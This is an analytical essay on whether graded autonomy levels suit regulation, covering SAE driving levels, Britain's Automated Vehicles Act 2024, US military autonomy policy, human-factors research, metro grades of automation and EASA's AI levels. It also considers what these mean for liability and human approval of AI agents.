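SAE's defenders can reasonably reply that the fault lay in Tesla's marketing and driver monitoring, and that a regulator could have dealt with both without changing the levels. J3016 states that a Level 2 driver must supervise, but it does not claim that a torque sensor and a small warning are enough to ensure this, and it never suggested the name "Full Self-Driving". Other companies gave their Level 2 systems more modest names and monitored drivers better, and NHTSA singled out Tesla because it differed from the rest of the industry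 in these respects.

I̶t is mostly right about the cause of the crashes.

It is less convincing as a defence of using levels in law. Autopilot and its more cautious competitors were all Level 2, so a regulator who looked only at the level could not have singled out Autopilot. California required less information about FSD on city streets than about a Level 3 system that drove slowly in traffic jams. Level 2 therefore does badly on the third test, whether a scheme tracks risk.

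This case decides the fifth test, whether people behave as the scheme assumes. Level 2 assumes that the driver watches continuously, but the field trial, the test track and the crash files all suggest that many drivers don't, or that they watch without being ready to act. Better monitoring would help with drivers who don't watch, but rather less with those who watch and aren't ready to act. The problem may not be limited to cars, since users of Claude Code approve nearly every prompt.

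A regulator could keep the Level 2 definition without assuming that drivers will supervise the car. NHTSA already said in its closing summary on Autopilot that a Level 2 car should have checks on the driver suited to what the system can do and what drivers expect of it. To turn that into a rule, a regulator would have to require the manufacturer to show that ordinary drivers who have had the car for a month notice hazards and act on them in time.

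## Britain's Automated Vehicles Act: legal roles in place of levels

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, most of which is not yet in force, will deal with half-attentive drivers by assigning responsibility according to whether a car needs a human to watch the road. If it does, that human is driving it; otherwise, a company is responsible for how it drives. The Act's provisions on authorising vehicles, licensing operators and prosecuting users do not use autonomy levels.

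The Act grew out of a 2022 joint report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, the official bodies that advise on law reform. The commissions consulted three times and received 404 written responses. They explained SAE's levels but did not tie any recommendation to one.

### Why the Commissions did not use SAE's levels

SAE's levels depend on what the designer intends, but a regulator has to verify that a car can drive safely before the law stops treating the person inside as its driver. The Commissions also found that even people working in the field disagreed about what each level covered. A Level 4 car can complete a trip without human help within its design domain, but people often thought that only a Level 5 car could.

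The boundary between Levels 3 and 4 was also a poor place to draw a legal line, because a car at either level may end up stopping in its lane.

The Commissions also objected to the duties Level 3 places on the user. SAE lets the user stop watching the road but still expects them to notice an obvious failure, such as a burst tyre, and pull over. The Commissions pointed out that fully attentive drivers often get this wrong, and that 612 people died in tyre blow-out incidents in the US in 2019. German law requires the user to act on "obvious circumstances", and French law requires them to make way for emergency vehicles. The Commissions worried that lawmakers would base lists of such duties on what the car cannot do, with little regard for what a distracted person can do, and that the lists could then be used to blame the user for the car's failures.

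They therefore recommended a threshold between Level 3 and Level 4. It is stricter than Level 3 because the user has to respond only to a clear request from the car, but less strict than Level 4 because the company may, if the regulator agrees, rely on the user to answer that request.

### A yes-or-no test for each feature

Under section 1 of the Act, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if it has a feature designed to let it travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously when its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention".

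The test separates supervised systems from unsupervised ones. Tesla's FSD (Supervised), as currently sold, would presumably fail it however well it drives. Wilson (2026) reports in *UK Automated Vehicles Bill and Autonomous Taxi* that Wayve and Uber have launched a supervised taxi service in London. Those taxis aren't travelling autonomously in this sense while somebody watches, ready to step in. The Commissions first proposed an exception for people who watch from a remote centre. Respondents objected that the watcher's location should make no difference, and the Commissions agreed.

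Whether a car can drive itself safely and legally is a yes-or-no question, but the answer depends on matters of degree. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. Officials could reasonably disagree about a borderline car, just as engineers could disagree about its level. But the Secretary of State for Transport has to decide, and the decision takes effect only when it appears in a public register.

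The authorisation covers the vehicle but must identify each feature that passes. For each one, it must specify whether the feature needs a user-in-charge, how it switches on and off, and where and in what circumstances it meets the test. One car could have a motorway feature that needs a user-in-charge and a parking feature that doesn't. If a car has several such features, it must be possible to tell which one was on at any moment.

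### Who answers for what

| Role | Who it is | Main duties | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | Usually the manufacturer or software developer | Make sure the vehicle continues to pass the test | The way the vehicle drives itself, through civil sanctions; false or missing safety information, through criminal law |
| User-in-charge | A person in the vehicle who could take control while the feature drives | Be fit to drive and respond to a request to take over | A driver's other duties, such as insurance and children's seat belts, but not the way the vehicle drives itself |
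| Licensed no-user-in-charge operator | An organisation that oversees journeys on which nobody on board has to take over | Detect problems during the journey and respond to them | Breaches of its licensing rules, through civil sanctions; false or missing safety information, through criminal law |

Under the Act, a "traffic infraction" is anything a car does while driving itself that would be an offence with a person in control, such as running a red light. The Secretary of State can then order the self-driving entity to prevent a repeat, make it compensate other road users, fine it, or suspend the authorisation. None of these is a criminal conviction. The Commissions thought regulatory sanctions would be better than prosecution at getting companies to learn from mistakes.

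This may look lenient, since a human who drove the same way could go to prison. It also depends on companies telling the regulator the truth, so the Act makes it a crime to give the regulator false safety information or withhold information it requires, punishable by up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if accurate information would have revealed an increased risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone.

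The rules are stricter when nobody is in a position to control the vehicle. It must be using an authorised feature, and a licensed operator must be overseeing the journey. Anyone who knowingly uses the vehicle without both commits an offence, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment if the vehicle kills somebody.

### When responsibility returns to the human

A car may ask its user-in-charge to take control by the end of a set period. This is a transition demand, and section 7 obliges the Secretary of State to make rules that secure five things as far as reasonably practicable:

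1. anyone who could legally be the user-in-charge can perceive the demand, including people with disabilities;
2. the period is long enough for them to prepare and take control;
3. the car continues to drive itself safely and legally during that time;
4. it gives another alert when the period ends;
5. it deals safely with a user who has not taken over.

The user stays immune until they take control or the period ends, so the company is still responsible for a crash three seconds after the first alert if the user has not yet taken over. A user who takes control just before a crash still has some protection if the crash results from something the car did earlier and the user then drives as well as a careful and competent driver reasonably could.

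There is no fixed takeover time in seconds. The Commissions found no single accepted figure, and treated the ten seconds in UN Regulation 157 as a minimum for motorway lane-keeping. Because the time needed depends partly on what the user is doing, they wanted official guidance on permitted activities, and a ban on sleeping and hand-held phones for now. They also declined to require every car to leave the traffic lane if the user doesn't respond, because some British motorways have no hard shoulder. They expected the car at least to make a controlled stop with its hazard lights on.

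### One crash, two sets of facts

Suppose a car with an authorised motorway feature runs into a slow van and injures the van's driver.

In the first version, the authorisation covers the road and weather, the feature is on, and the woman in the driving seat is reading email on the car's built-in screen. The car has given no alert. She is the user-in-charge, so a court cannot convict her of careless or dangerous driving if she can prove that she was the user-in-charge and that no transition period had run out. She will probably need the car's log to prove this. Insurers will also need the log's timestamps, according to a government call for evidence described by UK Parliament.

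The self-driving entity answers to the regulator, which can sanction it if a human driving that way would have committed an offence. The van driver claims from the car's insurer under the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, without proving that anyone was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

In the second version, the car is approaching roadworks where it can't drive itself, and it issues a proper transition demand. The woman hears it and keeps reading. The period ends, and the car gives its final alert, starts to slow down in its lane, then hits the van. Her immunity has ended, and prosecutors could charge her as a driver who did nothing while her car headed for the van.

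She is not automatically guilty of everything the car did, because under section 49 its behaviour does not count as hers if she did not bring it about. She also keeps her immunity if the car caused the crash by failing to deal safely with her lack of response, for instance by not braking for a van when it should have. She needs only enough evidence to raise this point, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. So the company may also have to answer for the second crash, and on some facts it will do so instead of her. The van driver can probably claim from the same insurer, though whether the car was still "driving itself" under the 2018 statute may be disputed.

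The car would have the same SAE level in both versions. The woman's position changes because she received a valid request and let the time run out. A court can check this against a log. The rule still assumes that people will respond to an alarm, which is more realistic than expecting them to watch an empty road for hours, but Eriksson and Stanton's slowest volunteer took about 26 seconds to take over.

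### What is in force and what is in dispute

Both crashes remain hypothetical. In June 2026, authorisation, operator licensing and the user's immunity were not yet in force, although a ban on tampering with self-driving software had applied since January. *Driverless Vehicles* (Lightwood, 2025), a transport minister's written answer, gave the second half of 2027 for full implementation. The government brought forward a permit scheme for automated passenger services to spring 2026 and launched a pilot programme in May, according to Future Transport News' *UK launches consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles*. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) considers road danger, congestion and accessibility as criteria for consenting to such services.

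The Secretary of State cannot authorise any car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. The government published a draft in June 2026 and plans to put the final version to Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). The Act requires the principles to aim for cars that are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall.

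The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the consultation on the draft, proposes requiring automated cars to match careful and competent human drivers, but not to exceed them. The department argues that this standard is above the average for human drivers, because that average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard too low for machines. Others said that nobody has defined a higher one and that setting one could delay cars that would save lives. When a previous government proposed the same standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

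It is also unclear how to measure whether a car is as safe as a careful and competent driver. The department wants to assess behaviour, such as vehicle control, hazard perception and obeying traffic rules, and expects cars that behave like careful drivers to be as safe as them. This inference is weaker for software than for people. An examiner who watches a person drive well can assume that the person will recognise an overturned lorry, but software may drive impeccably for months and then fail to recognise one. The department also cites research by Waymo, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles. This is good evidence about outcomes, but it comes from one company in American cities and doesn't use careful and competent drivers as its benchmark.

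The draft leaves out the safety of handing control back to the user, which the department intends to cover elsewhere. This is a large gap, because the user's criminal liability depends on the handover. The Institute of the Motor Industry complains that the draft has no competence requirements for the technicians who repair and recalibrate these cars. Salisbury (2026), in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, also reports that a minister confirmed in November that regulators would keep monitoring cars once they were on the road.

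Cars that need supervision remain under ordinary driving law, so the Act does little about inattentive Tesla drivers beyond restricting how such cars are marketed. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026) summarises regulations that reserve eight terms, including "self-driving" and "autonomous", for authorised or listed vehicles. "Autopilot" is not among them, but the Commissions had also recommended a broader offence of confusing drivers about the need to pay attention.

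### Does the Act support levels for AI agents?

*Levels of Autonomy*, a 2024 workshop paper by Smakman, Soder and colleagues, used the Act as a case study in liability for AI agents. A policy brief based on the paper, Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), proposes five levels of agent autonomy. Users would carry most of the liability at the lower levels, and developers would carry more as users lost control. The Act does support the underlying principle that people should answer for what they can control.

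But the brief gets the Act wrong in several places. It describes both British statutes as having "a classification scheme based on levels of autonomy", whereas the 2024 Act has a single threshold and two modes, with and without a user-in-charge. One could call the modes levels, since they are named classes that divide control between human and machine, and the Commissions noted that their categories resembled a three-part scale from British insurers. Even so, responsibility switches when an authorised feature is turned on, and switches back when the user takes over or a transition period runs out, rather than shifting gradually along a scale.

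The Act protects the user-in-charge from liability for the driving, as the brief correctly explains in an earlier passage, but the brief also states that users are liable when they are "in charge" of the vehicle. It repeats the mistake when it applies the phrase to agents, putting users "in charge", and therefore liable, at levels 1 to 3. Manufacturers face civil sanctions for infractions, but the brief describes them as directly liable for driving offences. The user's immunity under the 2024 Act is from criminal charges, whereas the brief is mostly about compensation, for which the 2018 statute makes the insurer pay first.

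Interface argues that levels would encourage developers to add better controls, such as user approval for payments, because an agent with such controls would carry less liability. That is plausible, but levels would also encourage developers to add approval prompts that nobody reads. Users of Claude Code already approve nearly every prompt, and under this scheme each approval could help shift blame to the user. The Commissions anticipated a similar problem with Level 3. Their solution was to make the human responsible only after the system issues a request that the person can perceive and has time to act on, and to require the system to stay safe in the meantime. A regulator could apply the same conditions to an agent's approval prompts without giving the agent a level.

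### An agent with no licensed operator

Suppose a shop builds a refund agent on an AI company's model. An employee starts it one evening and goes home, and overnight it pays hundreds of refunds to the wrong customers. The equivalent on the road would be an empty car, which would need a licensed operator to detect the problem and respond. No such licence exists for agents, but the shop is the closest match to that operator, since it decides what the agent can spend and whether anyone is on duty.

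The AI company looks more like the self-driving entity, but it may not know which payment system the shop has connected. The Commissions faced a similar problem when they named the responsible company after the driving system. They changed the name after respondents said nobody could separate the system's safety from the vehicle's. An agent's safety likewise depends on its tools and permissions as well as its model, so making the model's developer answer for everything would be a mistake.

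Some of the Act would work for AI agents without a licensing system. Companies could record which mode an agent was in at each moment and who had accepted control. An agent can also meet the conditions for a fair handover more easily than a car, because it can usually stop and wait for an answer, though not halfway through a task like a database migration.

The user's immunity is harder to transfer to AI agents. A user-in-charge may look away because a regulator has examined the car, and Interface acknowledges that agents have no comparable authorisation. It warns that users who bore no liability might deploy very autonomous agents carelessly. The idea of a traffic infraction doesn't transfer well either. Speeding is an offence regardless of intent, but fraud depends on intent, so it is often unclear whether an agent's action would have been an offence if a human had done it.

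Cars also have compulsory insurance, which pays the victim before the companies argue about who was responsible. The shop and the AI company can divide the cost of the refunds by contract, but a customer still waiting for a refund is not a party to that contract and may have to work out whom to sue.

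## Why US defence advisers and some human-factors researchers turned against levels

Britain's Law Commissions left SAE's levels out of their recommendations in 2022. Ten years earlier, the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, had told the Department of Defense to abandon autonomy levels altogether. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), covered drones, ground robots and other unmanned systems.

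The US defence department had asked the task force for ways to use autonomy more aggressively. The task force concluded that the services were neglecting technology that already worked, such as automated take-off and landing. It objected to levels mainly because it thought they led to bad designs, not because it thought the military was giving machines too much control.

### What the Board found wrong with levels

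The military services were spending a lot of time and money on defining autonomy. They also drew up roadmaps that used the computer functions needed for a given level as milestones. Most of these efforts relied on popular versions of Sheridan's scale from the 1970s, which the Board thought the services had misread. Sheridan had offered a vocabulary for describing how a person and a computer share work at a given moment, so it was a poor target for a development programme.

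Like a ship, a drone can be at several levels at once. It may hold its course by itself while one person aims the camera and another decides where to send it next.

The Board called the studies of levels "counter-productive because they focus too much attention on the computer". Engineers who have to reach the next level will add a function to the vehicle, and they have less reason to work on the display that shows a commander whether the vehicle is still following the mission's priorities. The Board said this produced brittle designs, which need extra staff whenever something unexpected happens.

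It also thought that levels made commanders fear uncontrolled machines, when in its view "there exist no fully autonomous systems" and humans supervise every system to some degree. A safety regulator should be wary of this argument because it relies on a broad definition of "supervise" that includes setting a machine's limits in advance. Under that definition, a coding agent that runs all night while everyone is asleep is still supervised.

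The Board's evidence was a review of studies, briefings and its members' observations. The Board did not compare programmes that used levels with programmes that didn't. It also reported that the services had rushed drones into war with little time for training or planning, which alone could explain much of the extra staffing. The Board makes a good case that people misused levels, but a weaker one that levels caused the brittle designs.

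### Three views of a drone

In place of levels, the Board recommended looking at every design in three ways.

The "cognitive echelon" view covers everyone who uses the system: the operator who controls the vehicle and its sensors, the team leader who plans the mission, and the commander who has to understand the whole situation. At each rank, designers decide which functions go to a person, a computer or both. In the timeline view, they make the same decision for the start, middle and end of a mission.

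The third view covers five trade-offs. More automation can improve performance in expected conditions but make the system worse at handling surprises. The system can also follow a plan efficiently but miss signs that the plan no longer fits. The other three trade-offs are between central and distributed control, between local detail and the wider picture, and between short-term and long-term goals.

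The Board's main example was the Predator, a remotely piloted military drone. It collected so much data that the military needed 30% more analysts to sort through it, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. An engineer who asked only how well the Predator flew itself would have missed this problem, because it arose on the ground. The Board also estimated that automating take-off and landing could avoid 30% of the operating costs. Take-off and landing are a small part of the mission, so a single autonomy level for the whole flight would probably have hidden this saving too.

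The Board presented the framework as a starting point, and it had at least some influence. Bornstein (2015), in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, repeated the recommendation to industry on behalf of the Pentagon's autonomy researchers. But the framework is a set of questions for designers and has no classes, so an official can't use it to decide which drones need special approval.

### The classes in Directive 3000.09

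The Pentagon did need to decide which weapons required special approval. In November 2012, four months after the Board's report, it issued Directive 3000.09, which sorts weapons into classes. The revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines them as follows:

| Class | Who selects the target | The operator's part |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Chooses the individual targets, or a specific group of them |
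| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Can step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable |
| Autonomous | The weapon | Activates it, after which it needs no further input |

The second class is a subset of the third. The classification depends on one function, target selection. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and prioritise possible targets and control when it fires, as long as an operator decides which targets it engages. The directive avoids one of the faults the Board had found, because nobody has to rate the autonomy of the whole weapon.

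A missile's class can still depend partly on its crew's procedures, much as a coding agent's class depends on whether anyone is watching it. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. They count as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics that make it likely that the missile's sensor will detect only the targets they chose.

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, but operator-supervised weapons are exempt only for certain defensive uses against objects, not people. For example, a warship's gun that picks out and shoots down incoming missiles while an officer watches is exempt. The same gun would need senior approval if the navy sent it out to hunt enemy boats, even though the officer could still stop it and its class would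 be the same. Because the directive considers purpose and target as well as class, it is a better guide to risk than class alone.

The senior officials have to verify, among other things, that the weapon will finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or ask for more input. Before the weapon is fielded, they also check the test results, the operators' training and the arrangements for monitoring changes. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change substantially.

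Weapons in every class must undergo realistic testing and be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Here "levels" refers to human judgment rather than the weapon's autonomy, and is used without a scale.

The directive does not ban any type of weapon, although Lawfare describes a widespread belief, even inside the department, that it does. A later Defense Science Board study, quoted by C4ISRNET (2016), found "no proscriptions" in it, only a more rigorous review. The deputy secretary can waive that review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to limit such waivers and make the reviews transparent. Without that transparency, outsiders can't easily judge whether the review is demanding or a formality.

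The directive also excludes "cyberspace capabilities", so an AI agent that breaks into an enemy's computer network needs no approval under it, however autonomous the agent is.

### The 2023 revision and later proposals

The 2023 revision kept the classes and mostly improved the procedure. It added requirements for AI, as well as a flow chart and a working group to help determine which weapons need review. It also extended the defensive exemption, which had covered the protection of crewed installations and vehicles, to drones and other uncrewed craft. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that it imposed no major new limits. One of them, Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, thought it was meant to give project managers "a green light", because they would know what criteria they had to meet. Human Rights Watch noted that the revision dropped the word "human" before "operator", but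 the glossary still defines an operator as a person.

A presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive (Tan 2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*). Parts of the 2023 text may therefore change.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put the review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The phrase about human judgement has never been clearly defined, so the committee lists things a weapon must have, including a way for operators to intervene, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of how the weapon selected its targets. An inspector can check for these without deciding how autonomous the weapon is. The draft would also set up a repository of failures and near misses. In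 the autumn the Center for American Progress was still pressing Congress to include robust protections in the bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

### Do levels predict how people perform?

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have argued about the more basic question of whether a system's level indicates how well people will do their part, especially when the machine fails. It should if levels are to be useful for safety.

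The main evidence that it does is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. More automation meant a higher level within one of the four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues had described, automation of a later stage, or both. For each experiment they calculated a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means that the measured outcome rose with every step up in automation.

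| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when a person has to take over after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people reported it | 12 | −0.24 |

With more automation, people and machines performed better together until the automation failed, and then the people performed worse. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls farther. The workload result was only borderline and varied between studies.

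The drop seemed steepest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In experiments that crossed that boundary, the correlation between automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. A plausible explanation is that people who have been choosing the actions themselves know what is going on when the machine stops. But the figure apparently comes from only two experiments, so the threshold is promising but not established.

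These results have two further limits as the basis for a rule. Ranks show that performance fell but not by how much, which a regulator usually needs to know. The ranking also fails when one system automates an early stage heavily and another automates a later stage lightly because, as Onnasch and colleagues admit, nobody can say which is more automated. None of the 18 experiments included such a pair, but a regulator would encounter them very often.

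### The objection from the control room

In 2018, Jamieson and Skraaning argued in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that these results do not carry over to complex work. They had spent years studying operators in realistic simulators of industrial plants, where such models had been of little use for predicting what happened.

Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that one of those four had military personnel do a task outside their expertise. They analysed the four separately and added their own experiment, with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. Across the five, more automation was associated with better routine performance for airline pilots, worse performance in a drone-routing task, and no clear difference in the other three. The nuclear operators' awareness of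 the situation rose with more automation, the opposite of the lumberjack effect.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to apply the averages to a power station, but it doesn't show that skilled people are immune to the effect. Only one of the five experiments, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no difference between degrees of automation. Under this method, "no difference" means only that the result was not statistically significant, and a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that levels may give useful predictions for simple work. For complex work, there seems to be very little evidence either way.

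They were replying to David Kaber, who had run several of the experiments and wanted to keep levels. By their account, Kaber conceded that the results were inconsistent but found levels "handy" and thought they were the best thing researchers could offer designers until something replaced them. Kaber wanted more detailed models and cited SAE's driving levels as a sign that practitioners found the idea useful. Mica Endsley, who had worked with Kaber on some of the experiments, also defended levels that year as a key part of designing autonomous systems.

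Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that more detail would fix the idea of levels, which had not produced reliable predictions in 65 years. They described a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling where a software architect at Schlumberger asked whether anyone was finding levels useful, and nobody said yes. They also cited several airlines that had given up rigid levels because pilots combine the autopilot, the autothrottle and other features in ways that don't form a single sequence.

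Kaber has a point about design. An engineer has to decide what the machine does and what the person does, and a list of options helps with that even if it predicts nothing. But this doesn't justify a law that lets a company skip a safeguard because its product has a low level, since such a law relies on the level to predict whether the safeguard is needed.

### What this means for rules on agents

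None of the 18 experiments involved a modern AI agent, and they often tested a different kind of failure. In the tests of taking over, the automation stopped and a person had to resume the work, whereas an agent is more likely to carry on and do something wrong that looks reasonable. The results on awareness are closer to that situation, because some of those experiments counted how often people followed bad advice without noticing. These results show the same pattern as the results on breakdowns, but more weakly.

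If the boundary that Onnasch and colleagues found is real, it is a problem for rules about approval. Claude Code in Manual mode is human-gated, but it has already crossed that boundary by the time it asks for permission. A regulator who treats human-gated agents as safe and supervised ones as risky would be setting the threshold after the point where people may already have lost track of what the agent is doing. To stay within the boundary, the agent would have to present its findings and let the developer decide what to do, which would be slower and would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

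The dispute about students and experts also matters for AI agents. A bank that trains staff to oversee its agents is more like the nuclear plant, so a regulator should want evidence from those staff doing that work. Someone who installs a shopping agent on their phone has had less training than the students in the laboratory, so the student experiments may be more relevant to them, although booking a holiday through an agent is much messier than any task the students did.

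## Metros and aircraft: where graded levels have served regulators

Graded levels have worked best on urban railways, where trained staff run the trains on tracks the public cannot easily enter. Engineers grade a metro line by how much of the train crew's work the system does. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is now building its AI rules around levels as well.

### What the system takes over at each grade

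The grades of automation (GoA) come from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body. The International Association of Public Transport (UITP)'s *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* (2020) lists who does what at each grade from GoA1 to GoA4. The IEC's *Railway applications* covers GoA0, in which the driver drives by sight, as on many tramways.

| Grade | Who starts and stops the train | Who closes the doors | Who acts in a disruption |
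|---|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | Driver, by sight | Driver | Driver |
| GoA1 | Driver, with automatic protection against unsafe movements | Driver | Driver |
| GoA2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| GoA3 | System | Attendant on board | Attendant on board |
| GoA4 | System | System | System |

At GoA2 the driver does little in normal running except close the doors, but still looks ahead and can brake for a person on the track. At GoA3 nobody has to sit at the front, so the operator needs another way to protect people on the track. That makes the step from GoA2 to GoA3 much bigger than it looks in the table.

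Another standard, IEC 62267 (SIST, 2010), applies from that step. It covers only the safety requirements that make up for the missing driver or attendant. It lists possible safeguards for each hazard, such as obstacles on the track, people falling from the platform, closing doors, a train starting while someone is boarding, and fire. To protect people on a platform, an operator can enclose it with screens and doors, or leave it open and install a detection system. By the end of 2018, 77% of stations on fully automated lines had platform screen doors, according to UITP. The standard's other safeguards include barriers along the track, obstacle detectors on the train, smoke detectors, emergency call points, and a control centre with rules for rescuing passengers.

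The main difference between an automated metro and a Level 2 car is that the car still relies on a driver to watch the road. A metro operator stops relying on a driver to watch the track only after installing equipment to replace that watching, such as platform doors, which work as well at the end of a shift as at the beginning. The control centre still needs alert staff, but they don't have to watch the track ahead of every train.

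In IEC's *Railway applications* (2025), a line's grade of automation determines which functions are mandatory and which are optional. The grade doesn't measure danger, so the transport authority sets the safety level of each function through a risk analysis of the particular line. Two GoA4 lines may need different protection if one has narrow, crowded platforms. A city can ask for "GoA4" in a call for tenders and expect every bidder to cover the same basic functions, but it still has to work out how reliable those functions must be.

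### How far the metro record goes

At the end of 2023, 60 cities had at least one GoA4 line, up from 13 in 2000, according to UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025). GoA4 lines made up 11% of the world's metro length (2,279 km) and 14% of its 831 lines. Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030* reports a shorter total length for the same year, 1,686 km, from a study by UITP and the consultants Roland Berger. The two figures may be based on different definitions of a metro or on data from different dates. Riyadh has since added six driverless lines totalling 176 km, according to Gulf News' *List* (2025).

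The safety record is harder to document. UITP describes more than 35 years of safe and reliable service, but it represents the industry and gives no accident rates. In 2019 a driverless train in Yokohama set off in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. In 2021 an empty train under manual control collided with a passenger train on a driverless line in Kuala Lumpur, injuring more than 200. The line's grade describes normal operation, and people still sometimes drive its trains manually.

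Decades of service in dozens of cities are good evidence that a metro can run safely without staff on board. They don't prove that the grades made metros safer, since fences and platform doors would protect passengers whatever grade the line had.

GoA4 describes the same division of work on metros and mainline railways, but it is routine on metros and still being developed for the main line. The European Union Agency for Railways uses the same grades for mainline trains, but ERA (2024) lists agreed requirements only for GoA1 and GoA2. It includes GoA3 and GoA4 for information while work on them continues. IEC 62267 also excludes intercity and mainline services, which often run through open country. The average automated metro line is about 20 km long, short enough for a city to separate it from everything else. Doing the same for a national network, with its level crossings and farm animals,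 would be far harder.

### EASA's levels for AI

EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper offers guidance to companies seeking approval and covers Levels 1 and 2 in detail. EASA starts from the four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues described in 2000 and adds a measure of authority, which it defines as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. Most of the examples in the table are EASA's own.

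| Level | What the system does | Authority the user keeps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full | Predicting how fast an aircraft will climb |
| 1B | Helps the user choose | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency |
| 2A | Acts automatically under the user's direction | Full | Landing automatically while the pilot can still abort |
| 2B | Makes some decisions itself and shares out tasks with the user as conditions change | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
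| 3A | Decides and acts, though the user can override it for safety after an alert | Limited | Drones flying in a fleet with one human overseer |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | None given |

To assign a level, the applicant first lists the system's users, the training they will have, the main tasks they will do with it, and the conditions in which it will operate. The applicant then has to justify the level it chooses. If different functions belong at different levels, the whole system takes the highest one, whereas SAE gives each feature of a car its own level. An applicant in doubt should assume the higher level. The level is "static", so it stays the same throughout a flight even when the system is doing something simple.

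EASA also warns applicants not to divide the system into very small functions. Software makes many tiny choices that no pilot would oversee, and classifying each one separately could put a simple assistant at the top of the scale.

### A radio assistant, step by step

As an aircraft moves from one controller's area to the next, the controller tells the pilot to change radio frequency. Suppose a company builds software for licensed pilots that listens for these instructions, mainly to help them stay in contact with air traffic control.

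Software that only displays the instruction as text is Level 1A. Software that suggests the new frequency for the pilot to accept or correct is Level 1B. Software that changes the frequency itself, while the pilot monitors it and can change it back, is Level 2A. A product that can do all three is Level 2A, even if a pilot only uses the text display.

In an intermediate case, the pilot accepts the suggestion and the software then tunes the radio. EASA puts systems that automatically carry out a user's decision at Level 2A, but it also notes that some Level 1 systems may act automatically and that this doesn't affect their level. An applicant could therefore choose either level in good faith, and would have to take 2A because of the rule about doubt. The rule is crude, but it gives the regulator an answer. California could have used a similar rule for Tesla's FSD Beta, which arguably fitted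 both Level 2 and Level 4.

The AI level doesn't indicate how bad a mistake would be, so EASA uses the assurance levels that already apply to conventional aviation software for that. For aircraft, the highest level is A, which covers software whose failure could be catastrophic. The radio assistant would probably rank fairly low, because a pilot who gets no answer on a wrong frequency can usually go back to the previous one.

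A system that shows pilots where the runway is during the last seconds before landing only presents information, so it is Level 1A, "lower" than a radio that tunes itself. But if it shows the runway in the wrong place in fog, everyone on board could die. EASA will initially refuse machine-learning components that need either of the two highest assurance levels, whatever their AI level. For unsupervised learning, in which software finds patterns in unlabelled data, it will accept only level D, which is for minor failures. The second measure therefore restricts systems with low autonomy and high stakes, which SAE's Level 2 lets through in cars.

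### How the requirements grow

The AI level and the assurance level together determine how much evidence the applicant has to provide. The applicant must always analyse safety, security and ethics in full, but can adjust the depth of the rest: the model's training data and testing, how the system works with its users, and any risk that remains because nobody can fully explain the model. EASA's slides from November 2025 mark some objectives as applying from Level 1 upwards and others only from Level 2.

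Human-factors requirements also grow with the level. A Level 2A system shares tasks with the pilot according to a plan fixed in advance, and has to give feedback on what it decides and does. A Level 2B system can redistribute tasks during the flight, so it also has to communicate well enough for the pilot to know who is doing what, and the applicant has to show that it does.

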